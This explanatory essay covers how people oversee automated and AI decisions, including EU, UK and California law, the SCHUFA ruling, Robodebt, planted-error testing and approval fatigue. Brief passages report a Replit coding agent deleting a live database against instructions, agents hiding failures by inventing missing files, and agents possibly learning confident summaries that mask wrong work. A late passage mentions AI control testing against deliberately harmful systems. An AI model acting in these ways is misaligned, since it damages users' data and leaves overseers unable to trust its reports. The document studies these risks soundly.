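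The interruption rate doesn't measure how well people catch errors. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Without knowing which turns contained mistakes, nobody can calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate from these figures.

It is also unclear how much review people gave up when they stopped approving each action. Turning off approvals removed a check on the agent's work if a new user had been reading every command, but a user who had always clicked "approve" without reading lost nothing and may now be watching more closely than before.

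In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, though these could include some of the most harmful mistakes.

Whether an agent's work counts as augmented or automated depends on which output a person judges. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. If a developer approves none of those actions in advance but reads the finished program carefully before anyone uses it, the individual edits are automated,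 but the work as a whole is augmented.

A final review of an agent's work can prevent harm only from actions that haven't yet had an effect outside the draft. Rabanser and colleagues mention that a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Reviewing the finished program couldn't have prevented the deletion. An organization could therefore let an agent edit drafts freely but require approval before it deletes data, sends a message or spends money.

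## What the law counts as a human decision

Several legal systems give people extra protection when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. This distinction is close to the one between augmentation and automation, and it requires lawmakers and courts to say how much a person must contribute before a decision counts as human.

### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organization that relies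 on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Regulators do not let an organization get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the system produces, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece on human control of AI. They expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

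The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, in which one company produced a score and another acted on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

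The Court asked whether the score met the three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court held that it is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan almost every time.

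The score was itself an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given her one, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organization can break it even if the affected person never complains.

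This approach resembles the earlier test for nominal review, which is whether the system's output alone predicts the decision. But as Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of the lender's behaviour rather than investigating it itself, and it set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

Strong reliance on a score also doesn't show whether the lender's staff can spot a wrong score. A bank that refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores may have accepted the only two whom SCHUFA misjudged, or it may have picked two at random, and the ruling would probably apply equally in both cases. That is reasonable if the aim is to give OQ an explanation of her score, since she needs one either way, but it means the ruling can't tell us much about how well a bank reviews scores.

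### Article 22 in 2026

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also loosen the contract exception. According to a recital in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), an organization could automate a decision under this exception even if a human could also make it. A lender with loan officers available could still argue that automation was necessary for the contract.

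The change may not survive. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft by the member states left it out. The Council, which represents their governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not list Article 22 among the GDPR amendments. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament is due to agree its own position in February, and negotiations between the two can start only after that. The original Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

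### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. This makes it harder to rely on a signature as evidence of human involvement, but the articles don't say what a reviewer has to do. A minister can settle that by regulations, with Parliament's approval, and could in principle declare a type of review meaningful even if the reviewers catch hardly any errors.

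The UK also reversed the default, so an organization may automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

Under these rules, the first human judgment of a case may come only after the decision has taken effect, and only if somebody asks for it. In the running example, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 outputs before they take effect catches 75 of the 100 errors. If the organization automates instead, and 20 of the 100 people it decides wrongly about contest the result, a reviewer who recognizes 75% of errors will correct 15. The right to human intervention still helps those 15 people, but it is a weak substitute for prior review unless most people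 with a good case contest the decision.

### Duties to oversee AI

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision. The EU's AI Act instead regulates high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring, lending and public benefits. Its Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the risk of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

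Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles address several causes of nominal review, including a reviewer without the power to object. But neither sets a minimum detection rate, and for most systems neither requires a person to approve each output. The World Economic Forum piece similarly argues that a law can guarantee overseers the chance to intervene, but not that they can tell when to do so.

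Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks matter because two officers who look at the same suggested match together may do little better than one. In Skitka's flight simulations, two-person crews did no better than individuals.

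None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it in an amendment adopted in June 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

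California has the most specific definition of human involvement. Under its privacy agency's regulations, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who sees only a score would fail the second condition. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business must tell people that it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

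In September 2026 California also adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The effect of such a ban depends on what "alone" means. If a manager's signature on a list of dismissals counted as human involvement, even when the manager hadn't opened a personnel file, an employer could still let the AI choose whom to fire. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, was meant to prevent this by requiring a reviewer to gather other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations, when an employer relied mainly on a system's output.

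| Rule | What the person must contribute | What follows if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Authority to overrule and knowledge to weigh the data, as regulators read it | The decision is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers can define further | The decision is usually lawful if people can contest it |
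| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training and authority to oversee the system | The organization breaches its duties, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California privacy regulations | Interpretation, analysis with other information, and authority to change the decision | People get notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes case-by-case checks on a large scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used the scheme to demand repayment of welfare benefits that people had supposedly received in error. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on it in 2023.

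Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The welfare agency, Centrelink, had long compared the income people declared with the annual totals their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could suggest an overpayment but didn't prove one, because an annual total doesn't show when the person earned the money. An officer therefore contacted the person and, if necessary, got payslips or payroll records from the employer to work out what the person had earned while on benefits. The agency could do about 20,000 of these reviews a year, so it chose the mismatches that looked most serious.

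Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the agency divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The annual total is A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, even though the student owes nothing.

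Averaging works for people with steady earnings but gives the wrong answer for many whose hours vary, who are common among benefit recipients. An officer can distinguish the two groups from their payslips, but not from their annual totals. When the agency stopped collecting payslips itself, it lost both the officer's judgement and the evidence that judgement depended on.

Once officers no longer had to examine each file, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The agency would have needed roughly 50 times the capacity to restore the old checks at that volume.

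The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and identified the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm it caused. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. In a 2021 settlement of claims by the people affected, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Around 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. They had been able to dispute the debts, which suggests that a right to contest may do little to protect people who no longer have their payslips or assume the government is right.

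Having officers handle the cases would not have been enough to fix the scheme. In its first phase officers still handled cases manually, but their instructions allowed them to use the average when a recipient didn't respond. An officer who has to apply a wrong rule can see that a debt looks false and still raise it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior staff in 2017 that the scheme was treating people wrongly, but the agency kept using averages until late 2019. The earlier reviews worked because officers had evidence about the individual and could act on it.

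### Whether a person is owed individual judgement

Averaging was inaccurate for many people, which is reason enough to condemn it. It is harder to say whether someone can object to a rule that makes fewer mistakes than officials would.

Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, argues that they can, on grounds of individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalizing from other cases. A statistical system can't do that because it works by generalizing. As the CJEU describes SCHUFA's scoring, the agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group did. More characteristics make the group smaller, but the prediction still comes from other people's behaviour. A human can notice a fact that no designer anticipated, for example that an applicant missed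 three payments while in a coma.

Suppose a rule decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, while officials would get 100 wrong. On Binns's view, the 50 people the rule gets wrong have a complaint even though the rule is more accurate, because nobody considered their circumstances. A defender of the rule will answer that officials would get 50 more people wrong, and that those people would lose a loan or a benefit just so that an official could consider each case.

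The disagreement is about whether people are owed a procedure or only the best available chance of a correct result. Criminal courts hold that a procedure is owed, since they don't convict someone just because 95% of similar defendants were guilty. That reasoning is persuasive for punishment and for benefits to which the law entitles people, but much less so for decisions such as which tax returns to audit first, where a mistake does little harm and an official will look at the return anyway.

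Human officials also generalize. An experienced loan officer judges an applicant partly by remembering earlier ones, and may do so less rigorously than a statistical model. Binns therefore relies on a person's ability to depart from the generalization when the case calls for it, though a person may also depart from it for bad reasons.

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared asylum decisions by different American judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Each applicant got an individual hearing, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the merits of their cases. Discretion can also allow prejudice that a written rule would expose, although a model trained on past decisions can copy it.

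*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied judges in New York City who decide which defendants to jail before trial. It estimated that an algorithm could jail up to 42% fewer defendants without increasing crime. The estimate comes from a simulation that had to infer what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the true reduction is even half that large, though, many people are in jail because a judge assessed them individually.

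Binns accepts that individual justice can conflict with consistency. Letting an automated rule decide only in a person's favour could reduce the conflict. A benefits agency could approve clear claims automatically and send every proposed refusal to an official, who would have to look at the claimant's own evidence. Nobody would lose a benefit without individual judgement, and officials would have more time for difficult cases. Their refusals could still be inconsistent, and nobody would examine claims that the rule wrongly approved.

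### Whether oversight duties do harm

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies and objects to the legal duties they impose. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the system, and some demand meaningful human input. Green argues that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm by legitimizing the algorithms, because an agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, and can blame that person when they don't.

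If Green is right, a reviewer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones is worse than no reviewer, because they make the system look safer without preventing its errors. Without a reviewer, the agency would have to defend the system's full error rate and might decide not to use it.

Green's empirical claim is too strong if he means people can never oversee these systems. The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County often noticed when their tool understated the risk, but they had their own evidence about each case and had learned the job before they had the tool. Many of the laws above don't guarantee those conditions, so the screeners' success supports a stricter oversight duty rather than the existing ones.

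Another answer is that even an imperfect duty gives people something to enforce. OQ could challenge her score only because Article 22 existed, and lenders would have used scores with or without it. Green could reply that the ruling helped her because the court looked past the lender's formal role, which fits his view that a human signature proves little. Both points seem right. A law restricting automation is useful when courts examine what the human contributed, but it can do harm when they don't.

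Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and produce evidence that people can carry out whatever oversight it plans. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Robodebt might well have failed at the first stage, since the government's own lawyers had doubted that averaging was legal.

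Under this proposal, the agency has to show in advance that its reviewers can catch errors, whereas under most current rules a person harmed by a decision has to show afterwards that the reviewers failed to. But approval before a system starts can't guarantee that reviewers will still be able to catch its errors five years later, when some are out of practice and others have never done the work without it.

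## How human discrimination can be tested and maintained

An organization has to keep testing its reviewers to know whether they can still catch errors. Its existing records are a poor substitute because headcount and training hours can stay the same while reviewers' sensitivity (d′) falls. A drop in the number of flags can mean that the system is making fewer errors or that reviewers are missing more of them.

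### Testing reviewers with and without the checker

Gan and Gan, whose model links better automated checkers to less human practice, propose a way to test reviewers. The organization first specifies the kind of error it needs people to catch. It then gives reviewers new cases, some with that error and some without, after independently establishing the right answers. Reviewers judge some cases with the usual automated checker and others without it, and the organization records missed errors and false alarms in both conditions.

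Gan and Gan compare the results in d′ squared because their model sums the squared d′ values of separate sources of evidence. The table shows one organization from their illustration, with a 5% false-alarm rate throughout.

| Who checks | Detection | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 50.0% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

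If reviewers make full use of the checker, the square of their d′ with it should equal the square of their unaided d′ plus the square of the checker's d′, as it does here. Reviewers catch half the errors without the checker, but if they caught only 80.4% with it, they would be adding nothing, because the checker can catch that many alone.

The reviewers might be deferring to the checker, or their evidence might overlap with the checker's. The organization could test which by seeing whether the reviewers and the checker miss the same cases when working separately. A pass-or-fail checker also provides less evidence than one that gives a graded score, which could explain part of the shortfall.

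Testing the checker alone on current work can also reveal a fall in its d′, which means it has lost information, perhaps because the work has moved outside the range of cases it can handle. Nobody would otherwise notice, because the checker may still run normally and return results.

The test needs many cases. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 wrong and 100 right outputs. The reviewer in the running example has a true d′ of 2.3 and would have about the same standard error, so a measured score from 1.8 to 2.8 would be unsurprising. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that range corresponds to catching 57% to 88% of errors.

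Most of the uncertainty in d′ comes from the correct outputs. The reviewer wrongly flags only about five of the 100, so two more or two fewer would change d′ by about 0.2. In this example, using 400 correct outputs instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

A test of this size would reveal a fall in d′ from 2.3 to 1.0, but two tests a year apart would usually miss a fall from 2.3 to 2.0. To detect smaller losses, the organization has to use more cases, combine results from several reviewers or wait longer between tests.

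If the checker stops working because the work has changed, reviewers will face unfamiliar cases, and a test on familiar ones will overstate how well they would cope. Turning off the checker also doesn't remove every shared source of error. For example, a reviewer and a second AI model may rely on the same incorrect reference document.

### Planting known errors

When real errors are too rare to test people on, an organization can plant some. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the image again without it.

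In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance.

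About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that screeners found fewer than 90% of the planted items on average. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if screeners can be made to retrain because of their scores. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year.

The number rose as screeners found more of the planted items, because scores near the maximum make it hard to tell people apart. The screeners may have become better at their job or learned to recognize images they had seen before.

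Screeners' scores on planted items help predict whether they will find real ones. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of these items, a lower share than they found of the planted ones, so an airport can't assume that someone who finds 90% of planted bombs would find 90% of real ones.

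Planted items may be easier to spot partly because some look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 professional screeners 600 images with planted items. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect was small. They estimate that without the misaligned items, screeners at the airport where the images came from would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

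A more serious weakness is that the system in Buser and colleagues' study didn't measure false alarms. Screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, and the system didn't separate these rejections from mistaken suspicions, so d′ can't be calculated from the scores. Screeners can therefore raise their scores by flagging more bags, and some airports reward or penalize them according to those scores. Systems that insert complete images of prepared bags avoid this problem, because some of those bags can be harmless.

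Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors in AI agents' work too. A reviewer who misses one might then take a break, switch tasks or retrain. They warn that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. The results are also subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim for it.

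Planted errors also measure only how well people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A company that planted only typing mistakes would greatly overestimate the accuracy of reviewers like those in the greenhouse gas experiment, who missed most errors that they needed to know the reporting rules to spot.

This limit matters most if an AI system might cause harm deliberately. Researchers in AI control design safeguards meant to work even against such a system, and they already generate simulated attacks to test those safeguards. Gan and Gan suggest giving these attacks to human auditors as planted errors. But a real attacker could choose a kind of attack the auditors had never seen in a test.

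Outside airports, somebody also has to remove the planted errors that reviewers miss. Otherwise, a mistake planted in a medical report could reach the patient's doctor.

### Whether planted errors help people catch real ones

Planted errors might also offset the low-prevalence effect by making errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the real displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T and showed them where it was, and they still rarely reported a T that wasn't there.

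In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar-looking items without making them inspect more of the display. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier baggage experiment by Wolfe's group, in which planting water bottles in 44% of the images didn't help people find rare guns. Planting one kind of error may therefore do little to help people find other kinds.

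Planted errors can also increase false alarms. Chen and Howe simulated breast screening with volunteers who looked for faint shapes in noisy images. In one arrangement, a single person checked each image instead of the standard two, and the researchers used the time saved to show extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

With the more realistic of Chen and Howe's two sets of images, detection and false alarms both rose while d′ stayed about the same, because the volunteers had loosened their criterion. In the other experiment, volunteers also took longer to decide that an image was clear (22.8 seconds instead of 13.5), so the extra images may take more time than the second reader they replace. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

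Their experiments were small and didn't use radiologists. Earlier studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts of frequent targets both improved d′ and loosened the criterion. The meta-analysis *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* also describes experiments in which the looser criterion lasted into later periods when targets were rare. The effect on the criterion is therefore better established than any effect on d′.

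A looser criterion is useful only if missed errors do enough harm. In the running example, the reviewer who adjusts to a 1% error rate catches 36 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. Suppose the organization plants another 300 errors, and the reviewer adjusts to the new frequency while d′ stays the same.

| Errors planted | Real errors caught, of 100 | Right outputs wrongly flagged, of 9,900 | Outputs to read |
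|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 37 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 59 | 185 | 10,300 |

The reviewer catches 23 more real errors but raises 148 more false alarms and reads 300 more outputs. With the costs used earlier (1 per false alarm and 0.1 per review), the extra catches are worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 7.6. If a missed error costs less, the organization should plant just enough errors to measure its reviewers.

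### Making people think before they approve

Reviewers who defer to the system may need something that makes them form their own opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, can reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues cite that work and warn that people may dislike such systems.

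The most direct method is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's, so that anchoring doesn't reduce disagreement between the two. But this takes up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Suppose a case takes 10 minutes without AI, 4 minutes when the reviewer starts from the AI's draft, and 12 minutes when the reviewer decides first and then compares. Deciding first on every case would be slower than not using the AI. Deciding first on a random tenth of cases would raise the average only from 4 minutes to 4.8. It would also give the reviewer some unaided practice and the organization an independent sample of the system's errors, but it wouldn't prevent anchoring on the other nine-tenths.

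Mitchell and colleagues suggest several less demanding steps. An interface could display the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a risky action, offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or let people choose whether to see the AI's answer. They argue for these steps in a position paper and do not test them.

Extra work doesn't always improve review. In the greenhouse gas experiment, people flagged fewer errors if they had to correct each figure they rejected. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets. The low-prevalence effect persisted when researchers made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, or split the display into two halves.

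The effect did disappear when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target instead of deciding whether a target was present. But baggage screeners can't rely on that choice alone, because every bag has a most bomb-like item and they can't stop every passenger to search it. The effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva also asked whether the chosen item was a target. People can look straight at an error and still approve it if they require too much evidence before reporting it.

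An organization that introduces a forcing step should therefore measure detection and false alarms with and without it.

### Asking for fewer approvals

A person who has to approve hundreds of actions will eventually stop reading them, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They recommend treating expert attention as scarce. An organization can specify what an agent may do without asking, use software to check whatever doesn't need judgement, and group related changes for a person to review together.

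Suppose a coding agent asks for 500 approvals a day, 25 of them for actions that could do serious harm, such as deleting data. The developer has time to read 200 requests properly. A random 200 would include only about 10 of the 25 dangerous ones. If the agent asks only about the 25, the developer can read them all and spend eight times as long on each.

The other 475 actions then take effect without anyone judging them individually, so the gain depends on having the right list of dangerous actions. As with deferral, someone should also check a random sample of the unlisted actions, because a harmful kind of action missing from the list would otherwise never reach the developer.

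Fewer approvals won't help a reviewer who is simply tired. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes, which is sooner than the half-hour after which Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approval, and that employers should drop output targets that penalize careful checking.

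### Practice minimums

Some regulators already require a minimum amount of practice to keep skills from fading. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed operator at a US nuclear reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. To fly a type of aircraft, a US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days.

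Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice was a better predictor of how well the pilots flew a manual approach than total flying experience was.

However, counting shifts or landings doesn't show whether people can still catch errors. An operator can complete 56 hours in a control room without seeing a fault. Three landings give a pilot no practice at navigating by radio beacon, which all but one of the pilots in the Boeing 747 experiment struggled with.

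The reactor rules partly fix this, because operators also take an annual operating test and practise responding to specified abnormal events. US aviation has had more trouble. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government audit found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots maintained this skill and had limited means of finding out how often they used it.

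Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check automated work. Reviewers would have to do a minimum amount of unaided checking and take a regular unaided test, and those who fell below the minimum would return under supervision. The organization would set the minimum based on the share of errors it needs people to catch. In their illustration, reviewers who catch 50% of errors unaided would need about 3.4 times as much trained skill to catch 90%, so a quota that is enough for 50% could be far too small for 90%.

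Routine checking gives reviewers little practice with rare errors. At a 1% error rate, someone who reviews 200 outputs a month will encounter about two errors. If the organization plants 20 more and afterwards shows the reviewer which of those they missed, the reviewer will get practice with about 22.

People can practice through exercises instead of real work. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has taught some skills better than traditional clinical training. But an organization has to check that its exercises cover the range of cases people would meet in ordinary work.

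Gan and Gan acknowledge that no one has yet measured how such a requirement affects reviewers. They propose introducing a checker to different teams in random order and testing everyone's unaided detection over time. Randomly giving some teams extra training would show whether the training makes up for the practice they lose.

### How an AI system can make its errors easier to catch

Many AI products carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. The warning is true, but it applies equally to every output, so it can't help anyone find the wrong ones. The system that assigns 90% confidence to everything has the same problem.

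A more useful system would show which of its outputs are uncertain. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, considers software that classifies bone marrow cells to help diagnose a blood cancer. If the software gives a 52% chance that a cell is a plasma cell and a 48% chance that it is something else, reporting only "plasma cell" hides the information a pathologist most needs. Gitau argues that the software should show its uncertainty or leave such cells to an expert, and that the interface should make it easy to disagree.

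Gitau's argument is persuasive for borderline cells, but it doesn't cover errors the software makes with high confidence. Marking doubtful outputs may make those errors easier to miss, if pathologists take a missing mark as a sign that they needn't look. An organization can test for this by planting errors in unmarked outputs.

A system can also show evidence for its answer, but this is useful only if people can check the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. With a link to the exact passage that supports a claim, or an automatic log of the agent's actions, a reviewer can check the agent's own account.

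That comparison matters because agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by inventing a file they couldn't find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing for this with impossible tasks, such as asking an agent to summarize a file that someone has deliberately deleted. The agent passes if it reports that the file is missing instead of producing a summary.

Training could make these problems worse. If a developer trains an agent on people's approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever is short and confident, the agent may learn to write short, confident summaries even when its work is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues say this could happen but do not report having observed it. They recommend checking approvals against an independent measure of review quality before using them in training.

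When someone wants to learn, an AI system can offer practice instead of an answer. In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of people with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and 27% mainly for hints or clarification. The share of problems they solved without AI fell by 11 percentage points from the pretest in the first group and rose by 5 points in the second.

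The school mathematics trial, which included a tutoring version of GPT-4, is better evidence that this kind of help does less harm, because people in the other study chose how to use the AI.

Hints are a nuisance to someone who just needs the answer, so an assistant shouldn't impose them on everyone. But trainees under time pressure may not ask for practice, even when their employer will later rely on them to check the assistant's work. The employer could set up the assistant to let trainees try before it gives the answer.

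AI companies can write such behaviour into the rules they set for their models. OpenAI explains its formal framework of this kind in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). To find out whether a rule about doubt or evidence works, a company would have to test the model's users as well as the model, because users may still miss the same errors even when the model follows the rule perfectly.

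### Skills that are not worth keeping

Testing and practice cost money, and some skills aren't worth the expense. Few accountants need to add long columns of figures by hand, because a second program can check the first. Gan and Gan accept that an organization with another good way to check its work may need no human reserve, and they say their model gives no general reason to maximize the share of work that people do.

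The answer also depends on what the skill is for. A hospital that can postpone scans whenever its software fails doesn't need radiologists who can take over the full workload immediately, but it still needs people who can recognize the software's mistakes while it is running, unless something else catches them.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines and autocomplete. They reply that judging the documents a search engine returns is different from authorizing an agent's actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. That is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Testing the same reviewers repeatedly would show whether they are adapting or getting worse.

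Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. If a system did become so reliable that reviewing its work cost more than it saved, an organization could reasonably stop maintaining the skill.

Reviewers' skill is slow to rebuild, so before an organization cuts their practice, it should test whether its other checks catch the errors that the reviewers now catch. If it cuts practice anyway, it should stop counting those reviewers as a safeguard.
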